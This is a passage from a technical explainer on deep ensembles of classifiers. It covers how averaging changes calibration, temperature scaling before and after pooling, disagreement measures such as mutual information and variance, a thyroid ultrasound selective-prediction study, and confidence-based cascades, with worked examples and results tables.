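2V also equals the mean of (p_i − p_j)² over all M² ordered pairs of members, including each member paired with itself. Rahaman and Thiery use this form. It is zero only if the members give identical probabilities, so for two classes, an average of calibrated members is calibrated only if the members' probabilities are always identical.

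In the two-clue example, the networks differ by 0.6 in 32% of cases. In those cases, two of the four ordered pairs have a squared difference of 0.36 and the other two have zero, so the mean is 0.18. Multiplying by 0.32 shows that the score falls by 0.0576. Calculating the score from its definition gives the same result. When the networks agree, which happens in 68% of cases, the squared error averages 0.0753 against an expected 0.16, and this difference of −0.0847 contributes −0.0576 to the score. When they disagree, the actual and expected squared errors are both 0.25, so those cases contribute nothing.

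Half of this fall is a real improvement. The average has a squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.160 for each member, so it is the better forecast even though it is worse calibrated. The temperature of 0.5 reduces the error further, to 0.118.

The formula also predicts that if all M members of an ensemble come from the same training procedure, the expected fall is proportional to 1 − 1/M, so four members produce 75% of the fall that an unlimited number would. Rahaman and Thiery's measurements on CIFAR-10 roughly fit this, even though the formula covers two classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. In a setting where averaging harmed calibration, ECE was 0.073 for one network, 0.124 for four, 0.134 for eight and 0.139 for fifteen.

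### Small training sets and mixup

Those measurements come from experiments with very little training data, where networks usually overfit and become overconfident. Rahaman and Thiery trained ensembles of 30 networks on as few as 1,000 images. They used mixup, which blends labels (for example, 0.7 for cat instead of 1) and so pushes a network towards less extreme probabilities.

On 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a single network trained with only standard augmentation, such as flipping images, had an accuracy of 64% and an ECE of 0.207. Mixup raised its accuracy to 66% and cut its ECE to 0.070. Averaging 30 networks trained with mixup raised accuracy further, to 71%, but doubled ECE to 0.139, because mixup had already removed the overconfidence and averaging made the predictions underconfident.

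Rahaman and Thiery's remedy, pool-then-calibrate, averages the members' probabilities and then fits one temperature to the average on held-out data. The average has no logits of its own, so the method divides the logarithms of the averaged probabilities by the temperature and applies the softmax again. The table shows ECE on four of their datasets, including Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

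| Training data | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, 30 networks | ECE, one network | ECE, plain average | ECE, pool-then-calibrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 images | 66% | 71% | 0.073 | 0.139 | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 images | 47% | 55% | 0.054 | 0.178 | 0.021 |
| Imagenette, 1,000 images | 79% | 81% | 0.145 | 0.182 | 0.035 |
| Retinal photographs, 5,000 images | 61% | 64% | 0.030 | 0.049 | 0.029 |

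Plain averaging worsened calibration on every dataset while improving accuracy. Pool-then-calibrate kept the gain in accuracy and at least matched the calibration of a single network. Its result on CIFAR-10 is uncertain because only 50 images were available for fitting the temperature, and the ECE varied with the choice of images (standard deviation 0.029).

Rahaman and Thiery also tested networks trained on all of CIFAR-100 without mixup. This experiment is the clearest evidence that the members' starting point matters, because every row uses the same underlying networks.

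| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks, uncorrected | 70.8% | 0.098 |
| Average of the uncorrected networks | 78.4% | 0.059 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 0.021 |
| Average of the individually corrected networks | 78.4% | 0.132 |
| Pool-then-calibrate | 78.4% | 0.034 |

Averaging the overconfident networks improved calibration, but averaging the same networks after calibrating them made it much worse. Even in the first case, averaging probably lowered confidence too far. Since the single networks had an ECE of 0.098, their mean confidence was at most 0.806. The ensemble's mean confidence can't be higher, so with an accuracy of 0.784 it was overconfident by at most 0.022 on average. That can't account for most of its ECE of 0.059. Underconfidence probably does, since the best temperature was below 1 in all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments.

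Earlier studies had mostly averaged uncorrected, overconfident networks, which explains the common belief that ensembling generally improves calibration. A second group, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), found the exception at about the same time. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, they tested mixup on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three kinds of ensemble: separately trained networks, networks that share most of their weights, and repeated runs of one network with dropout. In all three, mixup raised accuracy but worsened calibration. Strong label smoothing, which also softens the training targets, had a similar effect on calibration. AugMix, which combines several altered versions of an image without changing its label, did not make ensembles underconfident.

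Wen and colleagues proposed adjusting training rather than correcting confidence afterwards. After each pass through the training data, their method compares confidence with accuracy for each class on held-out images, then applies mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident. On CIFAR-10, it used mixup for cats and dogs in more than 80% of the passes, and for cars and ships in less than 10%. On CIFAR-100, an ensemble with shared weights that already used AugMix had an ECE of 0.030. Adding ordinary mixup raised this to 0.042, while adding the selective version lowered it to 0.024. On ImageNet, mixup raised ECE only from 0.020 to 0.021.

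Underconfidence on ordinary images can become an advantage on corrupted ones, where networks tend to be too confident. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, ordinary mixup lowered the same ensemble's ECE from 0.071 to 0.048. But Rahaman and Thiery found no such benefit on noisy CIFAR-10 images. Their networks, trained on 1,000 images with strong mixup, had an ECE of 0.066 individually and 0.151 when averaged. The noise had reduced the individual networks' accuracy only from about 66% to 59%, which may not have been enough to offset the underconfidence. Pool-then-calibrate lowered the ECE to 0.017.

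### Temperature before or after averaging

A developer can also apply the temperature before averaging, and the result depends on whether the temperature is chosen to calibrate each member or the average. In the two-clue example, each member is already calibrated, so its best temperature is 1 and the average stays underconfident. A shared temperature chosen to calibrate the average would be 0.5. Each member would then have a confidence of 0.941 while being right only 80% of the time, but their average would be correct in both rows of the table.

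Rahaman and Thiery saw this pattern on real images. When they used one temperature for all members and fitted it to the final average, the members were slightly overconfident and the ensemble was nearly calibrated. The ensemble's calibration was about as good as with pool-then-calibrate. Fitting each member's temperature separately gave worse results. Wu and Gales likewise found that the best temperature for an ensemble was consistently lower than the best one for its members.

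When the temperature is chosen to optimize the ensemble's own performance, it makes little difference whether it is applied before or after averaging. Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues compared the two orders on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) and found similar losses, though applying the temperature first was slightly better in most cases. Applying it after averaging has the practical advantage of never changing the predicted class, which applying it first can do because it alters how much each member's vote counts.

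Lobacheva and colleagues also found that even very large ensembles need temperature scaling. The best temperature could be above or below 1, depending on the data and the type of network, and it rose with the size of the member networks. Averaging apparently doesn't always remove all of a large network's overconfidence, so a developer can't assume that an ensemble needs sharper probabilities.

A single temperature may also not be enough if an ensemble is underconfident on some predictions and overconfident on others. Wu and Gales divided predictions into six groups by confidence and fitted a temperature for each. For an ensemble of Wide ResNets on CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 0.032 without correction to 0.018 with one temperature and 0.012 with six. For an ensemble of DenseNet-121 networks, ECE was 0.016 without correction, and neither method made a clear difference.

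### Averaging logits instead of probabilities

Some ensembles average the logits and then apply the softmax once. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each class and rescaling them to sum to one. In the two-clue example, averaging logits and averaging probabilities both give 0.8 and 0.5, so both need the same correction. In general the two methods give different results, and the limit on confidence applies only to averaged probabilities.

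Suppose one member gives three classes the probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Averaging the logits instead gives the geometric means, 0.50, 0.07 and 0.07, which rescale to 0.78, 0.11 and 0.11. Each member assigns a probability near zero to a different class, and averaging the logits keeps both classes low, so the ensemble is more confident in the first class than either member. That extra confidence is justified if both low probabilities are sound, but dangerous if one of them is an accident of training.

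Averaging logits also gives more influence to very confident members. If one network gives cat a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.30, the average probability is 0.65, but averaging the logits gives 0.87. The size of each member's logits therefore matters a great deal when the ensemble combines different kinds of networks.

Studies of such mixed ensembles have mostly measured accuracy. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports tests on CREMA-D, a collection of clips of actors expressing emotions. Some networks used the sound and others used the picture. Averaging logits was the most accurate method for every ensemble size from two to eight. Averaging uncalibrated probabilities was the least accurate, and calibrating the sound and picture networks before averaging their probabilities fell between the two.

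Calibrating the members before pooling them can be useful even though it tends to leave the ensemble underconfident. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) recommends it for combining a standard network with one designed to withstand changes in the data. It puts the two networks' probabilities on a common scale, so that neither dominates merely because it is overconfident. A developer can then calibrate the pooled probabilities too, by fitting another temperature to them.

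### How much correction ensembles need in practice

The gains from correcting the average are often much smaller than in Rahaman and Thiery's experiments. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, compared separate temperatures for each member with one shared temperature fitted to the ensemble's loss. The table shows the ensembles' ECE when 5% of the available data was set aside for fitting.

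| Task | Members | No correction | Separate temperatures | Shared temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| NCI1, chemical compounds as graphs | 4 | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Covertype, forest types from map data | 8 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| AG News, news articles by subject | 8 | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.021 |

Separate temperatures harmed three of the four ensembles, consistent with the theory. A shared temperature did at least as well as separate ones on every task, but it was clearly better than no correction only on CIFAR-10, where the ensemble was already within about a percentage point of perfect calibration. These networks were trained without mixup and were mildly overconfident (on AG News, for example, single networks had an ECE of about 0.045), so averaging alone had corrected most of the overconfidence.

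The result on chemical compounds conflicts with the advice to calibrate the average. One possible reason is a shortage of data, since 5% of that dataset is only about 164 compounds. But when Fredsgaard and Schmidt set aside 20%, the shared temperature still raised ECE from 0.039 to 0.048, even though it slightly lowered the loss. The temperature that minimises the loss need not minimise ECE, and ECE is a rough estimate on a small test set. When they set aside half of the data, leaving much less for training, the uncorrected ensemble was poorly calibrated, and the shared temperature cut its ECE from 0.086 to 0.041.

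Results from other fields differ. Mohammadzadeh, Prachaseree and Lejeune (2022), in *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics*, averaged ten networks on each of seven simulated datasets about buckling columns and cracking materials. Averaging consistently improved calibration, while temperature scaling helped comparatively little. General overconfidence in the networks would explain why averaging helped, but temperature scaling should then have helped more. The networks may have been overconfident in some ranges and underconfident in others, which a single temperature can't fix. By contrast, in the El Niño forecasts of *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), the ensembles' top probabilities were too low, mainly in short-range forecasts, and a temperature fitted after averaging largely corrected them.

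The amount of held-out data can determine whether a correction helps. With 50 CIFAR-10 images, Fredsgaard and Schmidt's shared temperature raised the ensemble's average loss from 0.129 to 0.544, with large differences between runs. Rahaman and Thiery also used 50 images but saw a clear improvement. The number of mistakes in the sample probably explains the difference. An ensemble that is right 71% of the time makes about 15 mistakes on 50 images, but one that is right 96% of the time makes about two, and sometimes none. If there are no mistakes, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and the fitted ensemble assigns almost full confidence to every prediction. In most cases, Fredsgaard and Schmidt got their best results by setting aside 1% to 5% of the data, which for CIFAR-10 is 500 to 2,500 images.

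## Whether an ensemble ranks its own errors better

Averaging the members' outputs can change how predictions rank by confidence, as well as lowering confidence overall. Each score depends on several networks, so it can contain information that no single network's output does. How much the ranking improves depends on whether the members make different mistakes, and a larger single network might improve the ranking as much.

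### How averaging changes the order

In the two-clue example, each network always has a confidence of 0.8, so its AUROC is 0.5, and no rescaling can break the ties. The average has a confidence of 0.8 when the networks agree and 0.5 when they don't. The networks agree on 80% of the average's right answers but on only 20% of its wrong ones, so

AUROC = 0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80

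Accuracy is still 80%, so the improvement is entirely in the ranking. A user who accepts only the cases where the members agree now has an error rate of 5.9% instead of 20%. AURC falls from 0.200 to 0.084, and a perfect ranking would give 0.021.

The improvement comes from the second clue, not from averaging. If the second network copied the first on a random half of the cases, AUROC would be 0.65. If it always copied the first, the average would equal the first network's output and AUROC would stay at 0.5.

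The members of a real ensemble learn from the same data, so they don't receive separate clues. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) credit Lakshminarayanan and colleagues with showing that deep ensembles give well-calibrated probabilities. They also credit them with the idea that members should agree less on inputs unlike the training data, where their shared training constrains them less.

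### Separating better ranking from better accuracy

An ensemble is usually more accurate than its members, which makes it hard to compare how well they rank their errors. Suppose a network gets 100 of 1,000 predictions wrong. Sixty of the mistakes have lower confidence than every right answer, and the other 40 are mixed at random among the right answers. AUROC is (60 × 1 + 40 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.80. An ensemble then corrects 30 of the low-confidence mistakes, gives those predictions the same range of confidence as other right answers, and changes nothing else. AUROC drops to (30 × 1 + 40 × 0.5) / 70 = 0.71, although the ensemble makes fewer mistakes.

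In this example, AURC improves slightly, from 0.044 to 0.042. Excess AURC stays at 0.039, consistent with the ensemble being no better at detecting the 40 hidden mistakes, so it is the fairest of the three measures here. By this measure, the five-network ensembles that Rabanser and Papernot tested on CIFAR-100 came 16% to 24% closer to a perfect ranking than single networks.

In *probly*, a larger and more recent comparison, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) don't make this separation. They tested 23 methods with a software package for measuring uncertainty. They scored selective prediction by averaging the accuracy of the accepted predictions over all rejection rates, which amounts to one minus AURC. On ImageNet, a single ResNet-50 scored 0.927 and a deep ensemble scored 0.935. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network, the scores were 0.993 and 0.997.

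Higher accuracy could account for a good part of the ImageNet difference. A perfect ranking at accuracy a leaves an AURC of

1 − a + a ln(a)

which is 0.021 at 80% accuracy and 0.017 at 82%. If an ensemble raised accuracy by those two points and left excess AURC unchanged, its score would rise by 0.004, half of the observed gain.

In the same benchmark, temperature scaling lowered the single network's ImageNet score from 0.927 to 0.914, a larger change than the ensemble's gain, which is a reason to interpret that gain cautiously. Temperature scaling barely altered the ranking in most other studies, so the choice of uncertainty measure may explain the drop. Hofman and colleagues rejected predictions by their total uncertainty, which is usually measured as the entropy of the softmax output. With 1,000 classes, entropy depends heavily on how much probability the many unlikely classes receive,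 and this changes with temperature. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, temperature scaling changed the score by only 0.001.

### Whether a larger network would do as well

An ensemble of four networks takes about four times as much computation to run as a single network. A developer could use that computation for one larger network instead. Abe and colleagues asked whether an ensemble offers anything that such a network doesn't.

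They trained five copies each of ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and formed ensembles from four of the five copies. They compared these with 137 existing CIFAR-10 and 78 ImageNet networks. They mainly measured accuracy, the training loss, calibration and the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true answer, coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

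In one test, researchers compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way. The researchers then calculated how much each improved on a single ResNet-18, image by image. The improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as for two ensembles of equal quality. The ensemble and the wider network therefore improved on largely the same images.

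Abe and colleagues also tested whether ensembles cope unusually well with shifted data. When many single networks are plotted by their accuracy on ordinary and shifted images, the points fall near a straight line. Ensembles fell near the same line, so their gains on shifted images were about what their gains on ordinary images predicted. The pattern also held for the Brier score, the loss and a measure of calibration, and for ensembles that mixed different network designs.

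These results don't fully settle whether ensembles rank their errors better, because two classifiers can have the same accuracy and Brier score but rank their errors very differently. Suppose the two-clue ensemble had a confidence of 0.69 instead of 0.80 whenever its members agreed. Its accuracy and the average squared error of its probability, 0.16, would then match those of either member, but its AUROC would still be 0.80 and theirs 0.5. The ensemble's poor calibration would offset its better ranking, while the members would be perfectly calibrated. Abe and colleagues also found no special advantage for ensembles in calibration, so a large hidden advantage in ranking seems unlikely, but they didn't compare AURC or the AUROC for detecting errors in their main experiments.

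Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 results give a more direct, though rough, comparison between ensembles and stronger single networks. An ensemble of five small networks had about twice the excess AURC (lower is better) of a single ResNet-18, but an ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks had a lower excess AURC than a single, much larger WideResNet-50. Rabanser and Papernot didn't match these networks for accuracy or compute, so these results don't establish whether a larger network can always replace an ensemble.

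Abe and colleagues agree that an ensemble reliably improves on its individual members, and they note that training one larger network to perform as well isn't always straightforward. They found only practical reasons like these to prefer an ensemble. Computation is another practical consideration, and Xia and Bouganis reduce it by running the additional networks on only some of the inputs.

### Errors that the members share

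Averaging can't reveal a mistake that every member makes with high confidence. If five networks all give a wrong class a probability of 0.95, the ensemble does too.

Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, measured how often two networks share a mistake. They trained networks on halves of CIFAR-10 and built two kinds of ensemble. In the first, the members started from different random weights. For the second, the researchers trained two copies of the same starting network on different halves of the data, then blended their weights in varying proportions. They set up the training so that all the blends had a similarly low loss, a sign that the two copies had reached the same region of possible weights. The first two columns of figures below give the share of images that both members of a pair got wrong.

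| Network | Members | Same wrong answer | Different wrong answers | Accuracy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-22 | Different starts | 10.5% | 8.1% | 78.2% |
| ResNet-22 | Blends | 19.7% | 4.5% | 72.2% |
| VGG-11 | Different starts | 11.2% | 7.6% | 78.0% |
| VGG-11 | Blends | 19.6% | 4.3% | 72.9% |
| One hidden layer | Different starts | 18.5% | 20.6% | 53.8% |
| One hidden layer | Blends | 24.5% | 16.5% | 52.4% |

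Different starting weights roughly halved the shared mistakes of the ResNet and VGG networks, but many remained. When two ResNets with different starting weights were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, compared with 81% for the blends. Random picks among the nine wrong classes would have matched only 11% of the time.

The exact percentages won't carry over to better classifiers, because these networks were trained on only half the usual data and were much less accurate than good CIFAR-10 networks. The figures for different starts are also averages over only two ensembles. The comparison between the two kinds of ensemble is more informative because it shows how much independent training matters.

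The ImageNet results of Hofman and colleagues also support this. Their tests included two kinds of ensemble that use fewer computing resources and whose members share many of their weights. These scored 0.912 and 0.902 in selective prediction, below both the full ensemble (0.935) and the single network (0.927). A plausible cause is that the members make the same mistakes, but sharing weights can also lower accuracy. The last-layer ensembles that Kalita and Singh tested share the most weights, since their members differ only in the final step from features to logits.

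An ensemble's average confidence can help detect a mistake that all its members make. If every member outputs the same probabilities, with only 0.55 on the wrong class, the average is also 0.55, and a threshold above that rejects the prediction. A score that measures only disagreement can't detect this mistake, because the members agree completely.

### Three measures of disagreement

Many systems flag likely errors by how much the members disagree, instead of by the highest probability in their averaged prediction. The simplest measure is vote agreement, the share of members that predict the most popular class. It ignores how confident each member is and gives many inputs the same score. With five members and two classes, the vote can only be 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2.

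Variance uses the probabilities themselves. For each class, it averages the squared distance between the members' probabilities and their mean, then adds the results over all classes:

variance = Σ_k (1/M) Σ_m (p_k^(m) − p̄_k)²

Mutual information uses entropy, written H, which is highest when the probability is evenly spread over the classes:

mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p^(m))

Mutual information is the entropy of the members' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Both mutual information and variance are zero when all the members give identical probabilities.

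Rearranging the second formula shows what mutual information leaves out:

H(p̄) = mutual information + average entropy of the members

The left side is the ensemble's total uncertainty. With two classes, it ranks predictions in the same order as the averaged top probability. Mutual information removes each member's own uncertainty and leaves the disagreement between members. Researchers often call the removed part aleatoric uncertainty, meaning ambiguity in the input, and the disagreement epistemic uncertainty, meaning a lack of knowledge that more training data could reduce. Ambiguous inputs cause errors too, so a score for detecting errors should include both parts.

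The table gives four invented images for an ensemble of two networks that classify cats and dogs.

| Image | Members' probabilities for cat | Top probability of the average | Vote agreement | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly unusual | 0.99, 0.80 | 0.895 | 100% | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Blurred | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
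| Unusual | 0.95, 0.15 | 0.55 | 50% | 0.32 | 0.38 |

If the averaged probabilities are accurate, the prediction for the blurred image has a 45% chance of being wrong, compared with about 10% for the slightly unusual image. Variance and mutual information rank these two the wrong way round, and they treat the blurred image as no riskier than the clear one. The top probability ranks both pairs correctly. It also gives the unusual image a low score, because disagreement pulls the average towards the middle.

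Abe and colleagues show that the earlier result, that averaging lowers the squared error by exactly the variance, also holds for more than two classes. Variance therefore measures how much the average improves on a typical member, not the error that remains after averaging.

Disagreement can rank errors as well as the top probability does if the members' own uncertainty never varies. In the two-clue example, each network's confidence is always 0.8, so the networks disagree exactly when the averaged probability is low, and all the scores have an AUROC of 0.80. The confidence of trained networks varies widely between inputs, and a pure measure of disagreement discards much of that information.

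### A direct comparison on thyroid scans

Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, compared these scores on the same ensembles. They divided 5,000 ultrasound images of thyroid nodules, 71.5% of them malignant, into five test sets of 1,000. For each test set, they trained five networks with different random seeds on 3,000 of the other images. They used the remaining 1,000 to decide when to stop training, calibrate each member and choose thresholds. The ensembles classified 88.8% of the test images correctly.

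| Score | AURC | AUGRC | Images sent to a radiologist | Malignant images with a suggestion not to biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged top probability | 0.031 | 0.023 | 32.3% | 0.14% |
| Variance | 0.036 | 0.026 | 30.0% | 0.22% |
| Mutual information | 0.045 | 0.030 | 31.1% | 0.39% |

All three scores rank the same predictions, so differences in accuracy can't explain the gap in AURC. A perfect ranking at this accuracy would have an AURC of about 0.006, and the excess above that is nearly 1.6 times as large for mutual information as for the top probability. The order of the three scores was the same in all five test sets. Sadib and colleagues had chosen mutual information as their main score to test whether disagreement could identify unreliable predictions. They kept that choice but reported that mutual information ranked errors worst.

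The last two columns come from a simulated two-step policy. Images with uncertainty above a threshold went to a radiologist. For the rest, a low probability of cancer led to a suggestion not to biopsy the nodule, a high one led to a recommendation to biopsy it, and anything in between also sent the image to the radiologist. With mutual information as the uncertainty score, 14 of the 3,574 malignant images received a suggestion not to biopsy.

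The policies differed less clearly than the AURCs. For the malignant images in the last column, the 95% intervals overlap: 0.03% to 0.28% for the top probability and 0.08% to 0.70% for mutual information. The second step probably narrowed the gap. When every member gives a nodule a 50% chance of being malignant, mutual information is zero and the image passes the first step, but the second step still sends it to the radiologist because its probability is intermediate.

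Sadib and colleagues also compared the ensemble with its members, using the top probability for both. The ensemble had an AURC of 0.0310, and single networks averaged 0.0324. This gain is only about 4%, and part of it may reflect the ensemble's higher accuracy. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.0012 to 0.0017, but it is based on only five test sets. Under the same policy, 0.14% of malignant images received a suggestion not to biopsy with the ensemble, compared with 0.26% with a single network.

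All five members started from the same ImageNet-pretrained weights, which may have limited both the ensemble's gain and the value of disagreement. Hepburn and colleagues cite work in which networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights ended up in the same region. Members with independent starts might have disagreed more usefully. The study also covers only one network design and two classes, and some patients may have contributed several images, which could have inflated the test results.

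### Where disagreement is more useful

The case for using disagreement is stronger for detecting unfamiliar inputs than for detecting errors. In *Courtroom Analogy*, Yoon and Kim (2026) detect errors using the entropy of the final averaged prediction, because it reflects the ambiguity that remains in the answer. For unfamiliar inputs, they instead use the spread of the probabilities behind that average. Their model is a single network that outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities, so their results don't directly test deep ensembles.

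Hofman and colleagues tested deep ensembles on unfamiliar images, using a score for epistemic uncertainty. On pictures of textures and wild species that don't belong to any ImageNet class, the ensemble had an AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.779 for the single network. On unfamiliar images that looked more like the ImageNet classes, the AUROCs were closer, at 0.783 and 0.777. The ensemble and the single network used different uncertainty scores, and some of the gain may also come from the ensemble being a better classifier.

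Abe and colleagues found a reason to doubt that disagreement among members detects unfamiliar images independently of the members' own uncertainty. Members disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers compared images with the same average uncertainty. Disagreement rose on shifted images because the individual networks became less certain, which a single network's output already shows. The shifted images still belonged to the known classes, so the finding may not extend to the textures and wild species in the other study.

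Sadib and colleagues also trained another thyroid ensemble on the original collection and applied it unchanged to 614 images from a different collection, which differed in its source, its share of malignant nodules and how the researchers had cropped the images. Disagreement rose on the new images, and a limit on mutual information that should have let half of them through let through only 20.5%. The remaining recommendations still weren't dependable, since only 72 of the 94 nodules that the policy recommended for biopsy (77%) were malignant, well below the researchers' target of 95%.

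Another proposed use is active learning, in which a system chooses the unlabelled examples that people should label next. Disagreement is supposed to help by marking the gaps that more data could fill. Hofman and colleagues tested this by averaging accuracy over successive rounds of labelling and retraining. With a deep ensemble, choosing by disagreement and by total uncertainty gave the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 (0.843) and almost the same on a set of capital letters (0.960 and 0.959). On an artificial dataset with five classes, disagreement did much worse than total uncertainty (0.783 against 0.857), and a single network trained on randomly chosen examples reached 0.875.

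Disagreement gave more distinctive information when the data changed over time. Hofman and colleagues trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, one example at a time on a simulated data stream. When the stream suddenly moved to a new region with noisy labels, disagreement among the trees rose briefly and then fell as the forest learned. Total uncertainty stayed high because training could not remove the noise, so the total alone would not have shown that the forest had finished adapting.

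## Using confidence to decide when to run more networks

Running every member of an ensemble on every input wastes computation on inputs that one network can classify alone. A cascade runs the networks in sequence and stops when confidence is high enough. The decision to continue should depend on how much the next network is likely to improve the answer. Cascades usually continue when confidence is low, which only approximates this.

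### How a cascade works

1. Run the first network on the input.
2. Average its output with the outputs of any networks that have already run.
3. If the top probability of the average reaches the threshold for this stage, stop and return the predicted class.
4. Otherwise, run the next network and return to step 2. After the last network, return the average whatever its confidence.

Some cascades skip the averaging and use only the latest network's output.

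Suppose the first network uses 1 unit of computation per input, the second uses 5, and the cascade passes 20% of inputs to the second. The cascade then uses an average of 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 units per input, compared with 6 for running both networks on every input. It also uses less computation than the second network alone, as long as it passes on fewer than 80% of inputs. However, each input it passes on requires 6 units, so the hardest inputs take longer than they would with the second network alone.

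Each stage needs its own threshold, because averaging probabilities limits how far confidence can rise. Suppose a cascade of three networks uses a threshold of 0.9 after both the first and second networks, and the first network gives an image a top probability of 0.6. Even if the second network gives the same class a probability of 1, the average is only 0.8, so the image goes on to the third.

### Results with image classifiers

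In an early example, Berestizshevsky and Even (2018), in *Sacrificing Accuracy for Reduced Computation*, added two early exits to a single ResNet. To set the confidence threshold for each exit, they first decided how much accuracy they were willing to lose. They then found the highest accuracy that any threshold gave on the images the exit accepted, and used the lowest threshold that stayed within the tolerated loss. On photographs of house numbers, the early exits cut computation by more than half and lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 95.6%.

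In *Wisdom of Committees*, Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020) built cascades from separately trained networks and averaged their logits. Many of their tests used EfficientNets, image classifiers that range in size from B0 to B7. An ensemble of two B5 networks matched the 84.1% ImageNet accuracy of a single B7, using 20.5 billion operations per image instead of 37 billion. A cascade of one B3 followed by three B5s reached 84.2% with an average of 6.9 billion operations, 5.4 times fewer than B7. It classified 67.3% of the images with the B3 alone and needed all four networks for 5.5%. On Google's TPUv3 chips, the average time per image fell from 127 to 23 milliseconds.

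To choose the thresholds, Wang and colleagues set aside about 25,000 training images and saved every network's logits for them. They then tried combinations of thresholds on the saved logits, looking for one that matched the target accuracy with the fewest operations. Because this required no further runs of the networks, they could also search 4,672 combinations of EfficientNets.

The choice of confidence score hardly mattered in a cascade of two vision transformers. The top probability, the entropy and the gap between the two highest probabilities all gave accuracies between 82.1% and 82.3% at about the same speed. The networks were slightly underconfident, but thresholds fitted to a network's own scores can compensate for this.

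A cascade that uses little computation on average can still use a lot on some images. One cascade matched B6 with an average of 4.1 billion operations, but some images needed 25.9 billion, more than B6's 19.1 billion. When Wang and colleagues limited the total computation of the networks, they found another cascade with a maximum of 15.0 billion operations and an average of 4.2 billion.

### What the trigger should measure

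Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best possible rule for a cascade of two classifiers. For an input x, let q₁(x) be the chance that the first classifier is right and q₂(x) the chance that the second is. Let c be the cost of running the second, measured in errors, so that c = 0.1 means that avoiding one error is worth ten extra runs. Stopping has an expected loss of 1 − q₁(x), and continuing has an expected loss of 1 − q₂(x) + c. Continuing is therefore better exactly when

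q₂(x) − q₁(x) > c

Applying this rule to each input separately also minimises the total loss. In a cascade that averages its networks, q₂ is the chance that the averaged prediction is right.

The table gives three invented images.

| Image | q₁ | q₂ | Gain from continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly blurred | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Taken from an unusual angle | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Clear | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

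At c = 0.1, only the second image justifies another run. A threshold on q₁ can't select only that image, because any threshold that selects it also selects the blurred one.

A confidence threshold is as good as the optimal rule if the second classifier helps most on the inputs with the lowest q₁. This happens when the second classifier is equally reliable on every input, or when q₂ rises with q₁ but more slowly. The top probability must also rank inputs by q₁, and in trained networks it does so only approximately.

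Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations in which a confidence threshold works poorly. In the first, the second classifier was a specialist, trained on all of ImageNet's dog photographs but only a small fraction of its other images. The threshold sent it every kind of image the first classifier was uncertain about, including many it was poorly equipped to classify.

The second situation was label noise. The researchers gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the CIFAR-100 classes. Both networks did poorly on those classes, so sending images from them to the larger network wasted computation.

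In the third, some classes were rare in training but as common as the others in the test. The larger network did better on the rare classes, so the gain from using it depended on both the class and the first network's confidence.

In all three situations, a learned rule did better than a confidence threshold. The researchers trained a small network to take the first classifier's probabilities and predict the gain from running the second, using held-out images on which they had run both. The target was 1 if only the second classifier was right, −1 if only the first was, and 0 otherwise. The learned rule brought little benefit on the standard versions of the datasets, where confidence already worked well. It could also overfit. When the dog specialist had also been trained on 8% of the other photographs, the specialist's advantage was harder to predict, and a rule that worked on its training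 images failed on new ones.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives a newer example of low confidence being a poor reason to run more models. It uses a cascade to detect false or unsupported statements in generated text. The most accurate model runs first, and the cases with the lowest confidence go to the other models. For three types of error, accuracy peaked when the cascade passed on 20% to 30% of cases. For another type, passing on any cases made the results worse.

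### Extra computation near the acceptance threshold

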